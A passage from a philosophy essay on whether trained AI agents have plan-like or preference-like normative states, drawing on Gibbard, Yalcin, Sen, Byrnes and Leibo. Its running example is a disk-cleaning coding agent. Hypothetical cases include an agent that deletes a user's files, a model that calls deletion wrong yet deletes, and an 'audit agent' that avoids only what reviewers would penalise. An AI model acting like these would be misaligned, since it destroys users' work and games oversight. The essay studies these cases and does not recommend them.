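"I ought not to delete" holds at only one of the four pairs, and the conditional holds at three. One of the two worlds is actual, but as Yalcin (2022) stresses in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, there is no actual hyperplan. So no fact determines which of the four pairs is the right one, and this makes the theory a form of expressivism.

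The conditional matters because of an objection that Peter Geach and John Searle made to early expressivists, now known as the Frege–Geach problem. If "deleting is wrong" gets its meaning from its use in condemning deletion, it is unclear what the same words mean after "if", where the speaker condemns nothing. In Gibbard's model, the conditional has its own content, and the usual inferences from it are valid. An agent that accepts the conditional has excluded the pair w₁ and h₂. When it sees the user's name on the files, it also excludes both pairs that contain w₂. Only the pair w₁ and h₁ remains, so the agent now thinks it ought not to delete. Yalcin (2016), in *Expressivism by Force*, compares normative sentences with formulas that contain a free variable, such as "x is even". The truth of such a formula depends on the value of x, and logicians combine it with ordinary sentences without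 special difficulty.

The bottom row of the table is less satisfactory. The conditional holds there only because the files are not the user's, even though h₂ would permit the agent to delete them if they were. The elementary rule for "if" gives equally odd results for conditionals about plain facts, so the problem is probably with the rule and not with hyperplans.

Uncertainty causes a problem specific to the pairs. Suppose the agent cannot find out whose files they are. A careful agent would think that it ought not to delete them, and would drop that thought if it learned that they were its own. Gibbard's model doesn't allow this, because to think that it ought not to delete them, the agent must have excluded every pair at which deletion is permitted, including those in which the files are its own. Learning a fact only excludes more pairs, so deletion is still ruled out at every remaining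 pair.

Yalcin's remedy is to apply hyperplans to bodies of information instead of worlds. A careful hyperplan can then rule out deletion when the information leaves both w₁ and w₂ open, and permit it when the information leaves only w₂. To evaluate "if the files are mine, I may delete them", we add the supposition to the agent's information and check what the agent's hyperplans then permit. The agent can accept this conditional while still thinking that it ought not to delete the files. The same method can also account for the pair of judgements that people accept in the Miners Puzzle. The change also fits Gibbard's requirement that a plan use only features the agent can recognise. "Buy low, sell high" fails because nobody can tell at the time whether a price is low.

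### Permitting an act and having no view about it

Expressivists who appeal to plans have their own version of the negation problem, which Nicholas Unwin raised against Gibbard and Mark Schroeder later developed. Consider the claim that the agent judges deleting to be wrong. We can insert "not" in three places:

- The agent does not judge that deleting is wrong.
- The agent judges that deleting is not wrong.
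- The agent judges that not deleting is wrong.

If judging an act wrong is planning not to do it, the top claim means that the agent doesn't plan not to delete, and the bottom claim means that it plans to delete. This leaves no meaning for the middle claim. Merely lacking a plan against deleting is again too weak, because an agent with no view also lacks such a plan.

Gibbard answers that planning involves more than deciding to act. A hyperplan either rejects or permits each option, where permitting an option means rejecting its rejection. The pairs then separate the three cases. Suppose the agent knows that the files are the user's. It judges deletion wrong if it has excluded h₂, judges deletion not wrong if it has excluded h₁, and has no view if it has excluded neither. Someone with a hyperplan need not have decided whether to do an act, since h₂ permits both deleting the files and leaving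 them. Yalcin makes this point in correcting Schroeder's remark that somebody with a hyperplan has always decided either to do an act or not to do it. If the remark were true, every act that was not wrong would be required.

Ruling out an option also differs from not taking it. In the traditional story, Buridan's ass stands between two equally good bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Gibbard observes that a wiser ass would eat one bale without ruling out the other, because it is indifferent between them. Yalcin finds this explanation surprising, because planning was supposed to be distinct from preference, and Gibbard now seems to need preference to explain what permission is.

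Schroeder's main objection is that Gibbard assumes the inconsistency that an expressivist ought to explain. Ruling out deletion is inconsistent with permitting it, and the formal model reflects this because h(s) cannot both contain an option and omit it. But Gibbard explains a hyperplan as the state of mind of an ideal planner who has decided everything. On his account, permitting an act is disagreeing with ruling it out, and he treats disagreement as basic. A plan to delete the files conflicts with a plan to leave them because nobody can carry out both. That explanation does not extend to ruling out deletion and permitting it, since an agent can comply with both by leaving the files alone.

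Gibbard replies that his opponents also rely on a notion they have not explained. They say that two beliefs conflict because their contents cannot both be true, but they don't explain truth. "It's a thieving world, and I'm no worse than the others," he writes. Yalcin considers this a little glib, and he is right, because philosophers have spent decades trying to explain what gives a belief its content. He would rather treat hyperplans as ordinary mathematical functions and explain conflict between plans in the same way as conflict between beliefs, by their incompatible contents. He must still explain how a state of mind comes to have a hyperplan in its content, but that is a question about how the state works, which can be investigated.

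### Innocent mistakes

Even if plans have the right logic, some normative judgements may not be plans. Daskal looks for exceptions among "innocent mistakes", acts that we endorse in one way and condemn in another. Many of these result from misinformation and are not exceptions. If the system wrongly lists a user's thesis as a temporary file, we can plan to delete it given that listing, and plan not to delete it given the truth.

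Gibbard thinks a person can also plan as he should, make no factual error, and still do the wrong thing. In his example, Socrates is in prison and must choose between drinking hemlock and escaping. His wife Xanthippe concludes that, if one is Socrates, the thing to do is escape. She also concludes that Socrates should plan by trusting his own considered judgement, which favours the hemlock. So she thinks he planned correctly but acted wrongly. Daskal replies that any reason to trust Socrates about how to plan is equally a reason to trust him about what to do. Besides, a plan is a decision made in advance, and there is little point in approving a decision to drink the hemlock while planning not to drink it.

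*Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Kurth 2014) defends Gibbard by distinguishing planners who doubt their own judgement from those who don't. Daskal is right about planners with doubts, who need the same adviser for both questions. But if Xanthippe is confident that escaping is the thing to do, she can set that conclusion aside and ask how to plan if she came to doubt herself. Her answer is a conditional plan, like a plan for what to do if she won the lottery, and it doesn't conflict with her confident one. This removes the inconsistency, but Xanthippe now endorses Socrates's plan only as a plan to make when in doubt, and Socrates may not have been in doubt.

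Daskal's harder case is Mortis, a psychopath who wants to murder and would still want to after ideal reflection. Daskal thinks we must concede that murder is the thing to do for someone with such a mind, because nothing Mortis could recognise counts against it. Yet the murder is still wrong, and if "wrong" only expresses plans, Gibbard seems unable to say so. He could say that we plan not to murder if we are in Mortis's circumstances but have our own characters. Each speaker would then be planning for a different situation, and they would no more disagree than Jeremy and Alice did when each planned for themselves. Plans about whom to resent don't help either. A second psychopath could agree that people like us should resent Mortis and that people like himself should not, and still think that Mortis did nothing wrong.

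Kurth accepts that murder is the thing to do if one is Mortis, but argues that we can assess planners as well as plans. Our plans about how to plan cover whom to trust, and on Gibbard's account we trust only people whose minds are statistically normal. We can therefore dismiss Mortis's judgement as the product of a deviant mind. Only people who share enough of our reactions can reach this verdict, and Kurth says that Gibbard openly accepts this limitation.

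That defence is fragile because it depends on which minds are common. Kurth mentions the possibility of a world with more Caligulas than decent people and leaves it unresolved. Trained agents make this possibility less remote, since an operator can run any number of copies of one network. A better reply, which Kurth raises in a note but does not endorse, is that we need not plan to murder for the case of being Mortis. A plan has to use features the agent can recognise, and Mortis can recognise a killing, but the plan does not have to appeal to him. We can therefore plan not to murder if we are Mortis, and this plan is our judgement that he acts wrongly. The same reply covers an agent that training has left indifferent to people's work. The user can plan, for the case of being that agent, to leave her files alone.

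### What makes a state plan-laden

All of this assumes that some states of mind involve plans. In *Expressivism by Force*, Yalcin asks what makes it correct to model an agent's state with one set of pairs and not another. He begins with David Lewis's account, which identifies beliefs and desires as the inner states that together cause an agent to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Yalcin adds plans by describing how they interact with beliefs and desires. Agents tend to act in ways that would conform to their plans if their beliefs were true. If their plans leave several options open, they tend to take the option that best serves their preferences. When they have no plan for a situation, they act on their beliefs and desires alone.

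Yalcin calls a state plan-laden if its content includes hyperplans, and on this account the state has that content because of its function. Plans rule out some options, and preferences select from those that remain. Yalcin is writing about people, but the account doesn't mention neurons, feelings or speech, so a machine with states that interact in this way would have plans too. In the coding agent, one state might track who owns a file, another might rule out deletion when the owner is the user, and a third might rank the remaining options by how long they take.

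The account also predicts that if the agent's plans rule out deletion, making archiving slower could lead it to leave the files alone, but it should not delete them, however much space that would free. A change in its belief about who owns the files should, however, make deletion an option again. If deletion only carries a heavy penalty in a ranking, a large enough gain will outweigh the penalty. Experimenters can test only a limited range of gains, so behaviour alone may not distinguish a plan from a very large penalty.

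Yalcin admits that his description is brief, and it may count too many things as plans. A permission setting that blocks the delete command is easy to exclude, because it changes which options the agent has, not which of them it rules out. A filter that discards any output containing the word "delete" is harder to exclude, because it does rule out options. But it does so whatever the agent believes about the files, whereas Yalcin's plans guide action in light of beliefs. A fuller account would have to specify how closely a state must depend on the agent's beliefs to count as a plan.

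Yalcin (2022) argues that deciding what to do and judging what one ought to do are different states, which raises the question of whether plans of this kind are normative judgements. Someone who walks over to a couch has to start with one foot. She may decide on the left while thinking that the right would have been just as good. Her decision rules out an option that she thinks is permitted, so one set of hyperplans cannot represent both the decision and the judgement. The two can also differ when people fail to do what they think they ought to do. Gibbard says that such a person is of more than one mind, and that the part of her that controls her behaviour never accepted the plan. Yalcin is willing to treat this as an idealisation in the model, but he thinks the couch example shows a real gap between deciding and normative judgement. In the version he prefers, hyperplans can model normative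 judgement, but it is a separate state that does not reduce to deciding.

On that version, evidence that a network works out its next steps in advance would show that it makes decisions. To show that it has a normative view, we would need to find a state that marks some of the options the network did not take as acceptable and others as ruled out.

### Hyperplans and trained policies

The following comparison uses distinctions from Gibbard and Yalcin, but neither of them makes it. A policy in reinforcement learning resembles a hyperplan because each covers every situation the agent could face. A policy that always picks a single action has the same form as what Gibbard calls a strategy, a hyperplan that permits exactly one option in each situation. But a policy contains far too little information to establish that every trained agent has a complete normative view.

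Suppose the agent's policy is to archive the files in a situation where it could also leave or delete them. A hyperplan that fits this policy has to permit archiving, but it can permit or rule out each of the other two options, which gives four possibilities. Two of the four rule out deletion and two permit it. Over ten such situations, 4¹⁰ hyperplans fit the policy, or just over a million. The policy would be the same whether the agent had ruled out deletion or merely happened to archive the files.

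The probabilities that many policies assign to actions are a poor guide to which actions an agent treats as permitted. If every action with a probability above zero counted as permitted, nothing would be forbidden, because the usual way of converting a network's scores into probabilities gives every action some chance. Setting a higher threshold doesn't help much, because an agent may rarely write an index to the archive although it sees nothing wrong with doing so, and may occasionally delete a file by mistake when doing so violates its own standards.

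The agent's action probabilities also don't distinguish indifference from indecision. Suppose the agent archives the files half the time and leaves them half the time. If it is indifferent, it has reached a view, because it has ruled out every hyperplan that does not permit both actions. If it is undecided, it may still leave open one hyperplan that requires archiving and another that requires leaving.

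A value function comes closer to a hyperplan. In any situation with finitely many options, at least one has the highest value, and we can treat every option with that value as permitted. When several options tie for the highest value, the agent can choose one without ruling out the others. However, this rule forbids any option even slightly worse than the best, so it has the same fault as defining "ought" by the best worlds. A single value function also does not show whether a tie means that the agent is indifferent or that its training left the matter unsettled.

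Several value functions could represent the difference between indifference and indecision. Suppose an agent has two of them. If both give archiving and leaving a value of 5, the agent looks indifferent. If one gives archiving 8 and leaving 2, while the other gives archiving 2 and leaving 8, the averages are still 5 and 5, but the two functions rank the options differently. Some reinforcement learning methods do train several value functions side by side. Differences in their rankings would count as practical indecision only if they did not come from different predictions, for example about whether the archiving tool works.

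A hyperplan also covers the situations of other agents, which a policy need not do. An agent can leave a user's files alone in every situation it meets without having a view on whether the user's colleague may delete them. If we ask a language model about the colleague, its answer is another output of its policy, and the model might not apply the same standard when it acts.

The most misleading similarity between hyperplans and policies is that both are complete. A hyperplan is complete because Gibbard defines it that way, and he represents an ordinary mind by the many hyperplans it has not ruled out. A policy is complete because a network produces some output for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Suppose the agent deletes a file in an unfamiliar format. Its policy includes both that deletion and the archiving of the user's thesis, but the agent may have had a plan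 only about the thesis.

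## Whether the content must be a plan or a preference

A plan and a ranking can lead to the same action in every situation. An agent that ranks archiving the user's files above leaving them, and leaving them above deleting them, archives whenever it can. So does an agent whose plan rules out the other two options. We need to know when the difference between these forms affects choice before asking whether a normative concept has to take one of them.

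### When a plan amounts to a ranking

A plan is easy to derive from a complete ranking. Any finite menu contains at least one option ranked at least as high as all the others, and the plan permits these top options and rules out the rest. If the plan must pick exactly one option, as the plans that Gibbard calls strategies do, the agent also needs a way to break ties.

Getting a ranking from a plan takes more. A hyperplan assigns permitted options to whole situations, and two situations can differ in much besides the options they offer. Suppose we hold everything else fixed and vary only the menu. The plan then has the form that economists call a choice function. For each menu S, it gives a set C(S) of the options in S that the plan permits, and this set is never empty. Around 1970 the economist Amartya Sen studied two conditions on such functions, which he called alpha and beta:

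- Alpha: if x is in C(T), and x also belongs to a smaller menu S drawn from T, then x is in C(S).
- Beta: if x and y are both in C(S), and T contains everything in S, then x is in C(T) if and only if y is.

Sen explained conditions alpha and beta with sporting champions. Alpha implies that a world champion from Pakistan is also a champion of Pakistan. Beta implies that if two players share the Pakistani title and one is a world champion, so is the other.

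The theorem is that a plan covering every menu from a finite set of options satisfies alpha and beta if and only if some complete and transitive ranking puts exactly the permitted options at the top of each menu. To build the ranking, let x rank at least as high as y whenever the plan permits x from the menu {x, y}. This ranking is complete because the plan permits at least one option from every menu. If the plan permits x from a menu S, then by alpha it permits x from each pair {x, y} with y in S, so x is at the top of S. Conversely, suppose x is at the top of S, and let z be any option the plan permits from S. By alpha the plan permits z from {x, z}. It also permits x from that pair, because x ranks at least as high as z, so by beta it permits x from S. A similar argument on menus of three shows that the ranking is transitive.

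The plan has to cover every menu for this to work. Suppose an agent only ever faces pairs of options. It archives when the alternative is leaving, leaves when the alternative is deleting, and deletes when the alternative is archiving. None of these menus contains another, so the agent cannot break either condition, but no ranking fits its choices. The conflict appears only when the agent faces all three options, because permitting any of them breaks alpha.

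Ties make it harder to infer an agent's standard from its behaviour alone. If archiving the files and leaving them tie for best and the agent picks between them at random, it may leave them when it has two options and archive them when it has three. Its behaviour then violates alpha even though its standard does not.

### An agent that avoids the most invasive option

Some standards that seem reasonable violate alpha without any coin. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent never takes the most invasive option on its menu, unless it is the only option, and otherwise frees as much space as it can. Leaving the files frees nothing. Deleting them frees slightly more than archiving them, because the archiving tool keeps a catalogue on the disk.

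| Menu | Most invasive option | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, archive | Archive | Leaves |
| Leave, delete | Delete | Leaves |
| Archive, delete | Delete | Archives |
| Leave, archive, delete | Delete | Archives |

The agent's choices from pairs fit a ranking of leaving first, archiving second and deleting last. By that ranking, it should leave the files when all three options are available, but it archives them. This violates alpha because archiving is in C({leave, archive, delete}) but not in C({leave, archive}).

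Sen gave a similar example of a guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. The guest is not confused, and Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is inconsistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do.

The agent's standard is more dangerous than the guest's. If an engineer adds a command that wipes the whole disk, wiping becomes the most invasive option, and the agent deletes the user's files. That is a good reason not to want such an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks a standard. A hyperplan can include all four rows of the table, because Gibbard's definition doesn't restrict how the options permitted in one situation relate to those permitted in another. So although every complete ranking yields a plan,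 many plans yield no ranking of the same options.

Violations of beta come from incomparability instead. Suppose an agent finds archiving and leaving incomparable, because archiving serves the user's request and leaving respects her control over her files. It therefore permits both. We then add the option of archiving with a careful index, which is better than plain archiving in every respect but still incomparable with leaving. The agent now permits leaving and indexed archiving but rules out plain archiving, which violates beta because only one of the two options it originally permitted is still permitted. An agent with incomparable values can therefore have a complete plan even though it has no complete ranking of its options.

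### Restoring order with reasons

Consequentialising restores a ranking here too. If the description of an option includes whether something more invasive is on offer, the following ranking reproduces every row of the table:

archiving with something more invasive on offer > leaving > archiving as the most invasive option > deleting as the most invasive option

As before, finer descriptions could fit almost any choices and so empty the ranking of content.

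Franz Dietrich and Christian List propose a more disciplined version in *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016). In their theory, an agent ranks bundles of properties, and its choices among options follow from that. Let P(x, S) be the properties that option x has when the menu is S, counting only those that motivate the agent. Then

x is in C(S) if and only if P(x, S) ranks at least as high as P(y, S) for every y in S.

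The disk-cleaning agent needs to consider only how much space each option frees and whether it is the most invasive one available. It ranks the most invasive option last and the others by how much space they free. This rule accounts for the whole table and for the deletion that follows when an engineer adds the wiping command.

Dietrich and List also let the context determine which properties motivate the agent. On a machine that engineers use only for tests, the agent might stop caring about invasiveness. An agent might instead care, on every machine, about how an option compares with the rest of its menu. In both cases, the agent's choices can seem to depend on the menu.

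A list of comparisons gives little guidance about new options, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted. Properties avoid that problem because they let us rank any new tool once we know how much space it frees and what the alternatives are. We could describe this ranking as a preference between bundles of properties or as a plan for choosing by properties, and the agent's choices would be the same either way. To find a difference, we have to ask what the agent's internal states do besides select options.

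### A step from judgement to plan

In *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), Ralph Wedgwood explains the concept OUGHT by its role in reasoning. Someone who judges that she ought to archive the files thereby commits herself to making archiving part of her plans, and would be irrational not to do so. In earlier work he treated "better" similarly, except that the judgement commits the thinker to a preference instead of a plan. Wedgwood is a cognitivist, so he takes these judgements to be beliefs. He uses plans and preferences to explain the concepts, but does not think the judgements consist in them.

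Wedgwood's account predicts two states where Gibbard's predicts one. Suppose the coding agent writes "I ought not to delete these files" in its working notes before it issues a command, and an engineer stops the notes from influencing the command. If the sentence expresses the kind of judgement Wedgwood describes, the agent may delete the files and still draw conclusions from the judgement. It might infer that it ought to warn the user, or that another agent would be making a mistake if it deleted the files. For Gibbard, a judgement that no longer affects what the agent decides either no longer exists or survives only in a part of the mind that isn't in control.

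A trained agent could plausibly have both states and usually move from one to the other. It is less clear that this would satisfy Wedgwood's account, on which a thinker rationally should make that move. A network that makes it 95% of the time might be a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes, or it might have only a statistical tendency to make the move. We could not tell which from its behaviour alone.

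Wedgwood is one of several philosophers who explain meaning by role in inference. Many of the others, usually called moral inferentialists, deny that moral statements represent anything, and offer their view as a replacement for expressivism. Robert Brandom holds that moral sentences make explicit the practical reasoning people already follow. People who infer "I shall not repeat the gossip" from "repeating the gossip would gratuitously harm someone" can make their commitment to that inference explicit by saying "it is wrong to inflict gratuitous harm". Incurvati and Schlöder instead explain "wrong" in terms of disapproval. On their account, asserting that stealing is wrong commits the speaker to disapproving of it, and disapproving of it entitles her to the assertion.

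Brown (2025), in *Moral inferentialism and moral psychology*, assesses this non-representational version and sets Wedgwood's aside. Its supporters claim that it needs no special theory of moral thought, because moral claims express ordinary beliefs. Brown asks what it is to have such a belief if it represents nothing. One answer is that it is a disposition to assert the corresponding sentence sincerely. But this disposition is not sufficient for belief, because people can be wrong about what they believe, through self-deception or by repeating what they have heard. Nor is it necessary, because people can hold a belief that they discover only on reflection.

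Brown argues that what remains is the role moral beliefs play in directing actions and feelings. Someone feels guilty because she thinks she acted wrongly, or gives up dairy products because of her views about supporting certain industries. Expressivists already describe states that direct a person in this way without representing anything. If inferentialists may assume that such states also stand in logical relations to one another, expressivists may assume it too, and they would then have an answer to the Frege–Geach problem. Brown has not built the theory of these states that both sides would need, and he expects the best view to combine elements of each. But his argument weakens the idea that inferentialists can avoid the expressivist's questions about the mind.

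Brown is writing about people, but the objection is stronger for language models. Training gives a model a broad disposition to assert moral sentences in suitable circumstances. If that were enough for moral belief, nearly every current model would have moral beliefs, including one that says deletion is wrong but deletes anyway. If Brown is right, we should look at what the supposed belief guides besides assertion.

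### Signals of value and commands for more

Pleasures, pains, emotions and moods all feel good or bad to some degree. Psychologists call this quality valence, and many think people and other animals use it as a common scale to compare options without reasoning in words. Normative concepts may be built from valence, and philosophers' disagreement about its content resembles the dispute between cognitivists and expressivists.

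In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) takes valence to represent adaptive value, roughly how much something helps or harms survival and reproduction. The representation is a magnitude, like the rough sense of number that lets an animal tell a large group from a small one without counting. Because valence represents something, it can be wrong. For example, a person who falls ill the morning after eating a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks, even if a virus caused the illness.

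*More of me! Less of me!* (Barlassina and Hayward 2019) holds that valence is a command. The command in a pleasant experience is to get more of that experience, and in an unpleasant one to get less. Commands can be satisfied or not, but they are neither true nor false. This view explains why a toothache motivates without any further desire, whereas the sight of an apple moves only somebody who wants apples. It also explains a loop that Barlassina and Hayward describe in *Loopy Regulations* (2019), in which the pleasure of the morning's coffee motivates another sip, and that brings more of the pleasure.

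Carruthers argues that the command is superfluous. When something turns out better or worse than expected, the brain uses the difference to adjust the value it has stored for things of that kind, and this explanation of learning doesn't involve commands. He also points out that people find it hard to look away from things like a gruesome accident, even though the sight is unpleasant and the command should therefore be to get less of it. If valence represents value, the attraction makes sense, because very bad things are worth knowing about.

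The opposing case rests on examples. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, imagines grateful villagers celebrating a general and a saint. Both feel proud, and their pride presents what they did as good. The general enjoys it, but the saint finds it unpleasant, because a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers replies that the saint evaluates her deeds as good and her pride as very bad. This explains why her pride is unpleasant but not why she feels no pleasure at all, a difficulty Barlassina had already raised for any answer of this kind. Even so, Carruthers's position is stronger overall, since it covers learning, choice and attention with one kind of content.

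On either theory, valence differs from a plan or a ranking in that it drives learning as well as choice, so a surprise should change what an agent later chooses. Carruthers adds that good and bad valence are two separate magnitudes, which the brain can compare but does not place on a single scale with a zero in the middle. He takes the signal to be about the cake or the bear, while Barlassina and Hayward take it to be about the experience itself. An artificial agent built on Barlassina and Hayward's model would have a motive to keep its own internal signal high, whatever happened to the user's files.

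Reinforcement learning offers a fairly close counterpart to Carruthers's signal. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues that minds represent states of affairs as better or worse, as well as how things are, an idea she draws from reinforcement learning. In one common method, the agent corrects each estimate of value by comparing it with the next. Haas borrows the example of a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, and 60% on Tuesday. The forecaster can lower her Monday forecasts for similar weeks at once, without waiting for Saturday. An agent trained this way has a number that carries information about future reward, which it corrects in response to errors and can use to guide its choices.

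There are two problems with treating that number as a normative concept. First, in many methods for training language models, the estimate is in a separate network that engineers discard after training, and other methods use no such estimate, so the deployed agent may contain nothing like it. Second, Carruthers himself says that valence does not represent goodness "as such", because it is more primitive than any concept of goodness. Snails, for example, can learn from good and bad outcomes but presumably lack the concept WRONG.

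### One option under two descriptions

In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes tries to explain normative thought in terms of valence, which he treats as a number that the brain assigns to each thought. A person who thinks of getting up will probably do so if the thought has positive valence, but if the valence is negative, another thought replaces it. All valence ultimately comes from innate drives, such as hunger and the desire to be admired, and learning spreads it between thoughts that tend to occur together.

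Concepts acquire valence in the same way. Someone who has come to like the moon will be somewhat better disposed to any plan or prospect that involves it. Byrnes calls this a learned normative heuristic. The heuristic gives a quick estimate of whether a plan is worth pursuing, but no particular action follows from "the moon is good" alone.

The most distinctive prediction is that one option can receive different valences depending on how the agent thinks about it. Byrnes's example is going to the gym, which is attractive as a way of keeping a New Year's resolution and unattractive as a visit to somewhere loud and cold. He suggests that the brain's learned estimate is roughly a weighted average over the parts of the thought, although innate drives can override it. Suppose our agent worked like this, with a valence of +3 for freeing space on request and −4 for disturbing someone's work. If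 the first consideration gets 80% of the weight, the thought of archiving scores

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−4) = 1.6.

If the weights are reversed, archiving scores −2.6. Leaving the files scores 0, so the agent archives them under one description and leaves them under the other, even though the options and outcomes are the same. A ranking of outcomes does not allow this difference. Neither does a plan that assigns permitted options to situations, unless we count the agent's attention as part of the situation.

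Byrnes's account also differs from Gibbard's on whether the order of reflection matters. In Gibbard's model, a thinker makes up her mind by excluding hyperplans, and the order in which she excludes them doesn't change the result. Byrnes thinks the result of moral reflection may depend on the path it takes. Each thought adjusts the valence of others, and once someone comes to like a way of thinking, such as trusting her gut, it changes how she judges everything afterwards. So two people who start alike but consider the same cases in different orders might never agree.

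He also expects a gap between the values people profess and how they act. Saying "I'm going to quit smoking" is itself an act, and its appeal depends heavily on how it will sound, while the appeal of quitting depends on other things. A person can therefore be sincere and still smoke.

It is unclear whether a trained network works like this. Its verdicts can change with the wording of a case, as Albrecht and colleagues found in older models, and training on human ratings rewards statements about values separately from the conduct they describe. But these patterns have other possible explanations, so they do not show that the network computes a single number for each thought. Byrnes's evidence concerns brains, where innate drives keep correcting the signal throughout life. A network whose weights are fixed after training would keep the learned associations but lose that correction. Shard theory,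 which extends a related idea to trained networks, replaces the single signal with many influences that are active in different contexts.

Byrnes claims that all normativity is made of valence, as bacteria are made of atoms. Even if he is right, we cannot tell from a thought's valence of +1.6 whether the agent regards archiving as required, permitted or merely convenient, just as a biologist cannot tell how bacteria divide from knowing about atoms.

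### Doing what such an agent does

All the accounts so far involve some state that favours or rules out options. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models choice without assuming such a state. It uses three questions from the political scientists March and Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? In its model of a person, a language model answers each question in turn, using what the person perceives and remembers, and the last answer becomes the action. The environment supplies no reward.

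In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she most likely eats the banana instead. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect here, but it would also change what she does in many other situations involving apples.

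In this model, the same sentence can be a prediction or a decision, depending only on whether it controls the person it describes. "Alice will eat the banana" is a prediction when Bob's language model produces it and a decision when Alice's does. Anscombe's detective and shopper similarly had lists with the same words but different uses.

Leibo and colleagues define norms by how a community behaves. A sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, and a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and that pattern holds among strangers across the group. Norms can matter a great deal even when they are arbitrary, as when Russian religious dissenters endured persecution over whether to cross themselves with two fingers or three. Some norms,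 such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, cannot be written down as rules.

The theory easily explains Sen's guest, because "do not take the largest slice" is a typical rule of manners, which people learn along with the situations it applies to. Unlike a fixed ranking or a fixed plan, the theory also predicts that an agent's conduct will change with the role it takes itself to have, even when the outcomes are the same. A coding agent may delete files if it takes itself to be clearing a retired machine, but archive the same files if it takes itself to be helping someone with her thesis. Leibo and colleagues expect failures to depend on roles too. A robot with a language model can already tell that a stray phone probably belongs to somebody and a sweet wrapper does not, so it is more likely to lose track of its role than to throw away the phone out of indifference.

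Current language models can satisfy this account more easily than any of its rivals, because it describes people as if they were language models. They are less able to keep up with changing norms. Norms can shift quickly. In experiments that Leibo and colleagues cite, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about a quarter of the group. A network with fixed weights will go on completing the old pattern unless its input shows that the norm has changed.

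As an account of normative concepts in general, the theory is incomplete because it does not explain how someone can condemn a practice that everyone around them accepts. Suppose everyone in a company deletes colleagues' files without asking, and nobody objects. An employee can still think this is wrong. For Leibo and colleagues, whether a behaviour is appropriate depends on how people treat it and those who do it, so she is mistaken if she means that the practice is inappropriate there. But she may well accept that it is appropriate there and still condemn it. Her concept therefore cannot be the concept of what people in her position do, or of what others would sanction. The theory still explains a large part of normative life, and perhaps most of what a network learns from text.

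### Why neither form is compulsory

An agent's choices don't establish that the content must be a plan. The argument that they do is that an agent guided by a concept has to do something with every menu it meets, so its choices always define a choice function, and a choice function is a plan. This repeats the mistake of reading a hyperplan off a policy. The choices come from the whole agent, including its habits and slips, so we can't infer from them what any one of its states represents.

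The concept REASON is a better test. Suppose the agent treats the lack of another copy as a reason against deleting a file. Other reasons can always outweigh this one, so the agent can make this judgement whether it permits or forbids deletion, and whether it ranks deletion above or below archiving. The judgement therefore cannot be a plan about which option to take or a ranking of the options. Gibbard can answer that it is a plan to give the lack of a copy some weight when deciding. That may be true of people who deliberate, but it stretches the notion of a plan considerably and makes weighing the basic idea, as Dietrich and List do. Fittingness concepts raise a related problem. As Brown points out in discussing Brandom, nobody can simply intend to believe something or to feel a certain way, so a judgement that resentment is warranted is hard to treat as an intention.

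A weaker requirement still holds. If an agent uses a concept to settle what to do, some state of the agent must make options more or less eligible because they fall under that concept. For OUGHT, that state must do more than make an option more or less likely to be chosen. An agent that concludes it ought not to delete the files, but still treats deletion as one attractive possibility among others, has not settled what to do. Something in the agent must play the role that Yalcin assigns to plans, at least when the agent acts on its conclusion. For BETTER, the corresponding role is to compare options, and the comparison can be partial, as it is for an agent that cannot compare archiving the files with leaving them.

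The plan or preference may result from the normative judgement, as Wedgwood holds, rather than be the judgement itself, and an agent may form it anew for each decision from reasons, learned associations or a sense of its role. An investigator who finds no stored plan or utility function inside the disk-cleaning agent has therefore not shown that it lacks the concept WRONG. She would have much stronger evidence if she found that classing a deletion as wrong never affected whether the agent deleted, what it concluded next, or how it judged the same act by somebody else.

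## What makes a learned state mean "good" or "ought"

Suppose an engineer finds a state inside the disk-cleaning agent that becomes active just before the agent declines to delete a file. When she suppresses the state, the agent deletes the file. The state guides the agent, but it might be about wrongness, the user's wishes, or the name of a folder. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) asks what determines what a mental representation is about, which he calls the content question. He finds no agreed answer, even though psychologists and neuroscientists constantly rely on such representations.

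The three agents that behaved alike in training and earned the same reward will serve as a test. The protective agent spares files the user may want, the folder agent spares anything in "Documents", and the audit agent avoids whatever a reviewer would mark down.

### What training selected a state for

Teleosemantics ties a state's content to its function, which is the effect that led a selection process to preserve it. A frog has a brain state that makes it shoot out its tongue at small dark moving things. Evolution kept this mechanism because it caught flies, so a frog that strikes at a speck of dirt has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Correlation alone would not explain why this is a mistake, because the state correlates with specks as well as with flies. A theory of the concept WRONG must also allow for mistakes, since an agent can misjudge what is wrong.

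Training, like evolution, can give parts of a system functions. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) builds on Shea's view that learning from feedback creates functions because it stabilises features of a system that have certain effects. In a neural network, training preserves combinations of weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its responses) when their effects are good and alters them when they are not.

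A function is not yet a goal. The heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin thinks the same of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned by supervised learning: after each guess it received the correct label, and its guess had no influence on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, an action does affect what the agent meets next, and the learning method uses this fact. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and corrects it by the error

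r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the best action there.

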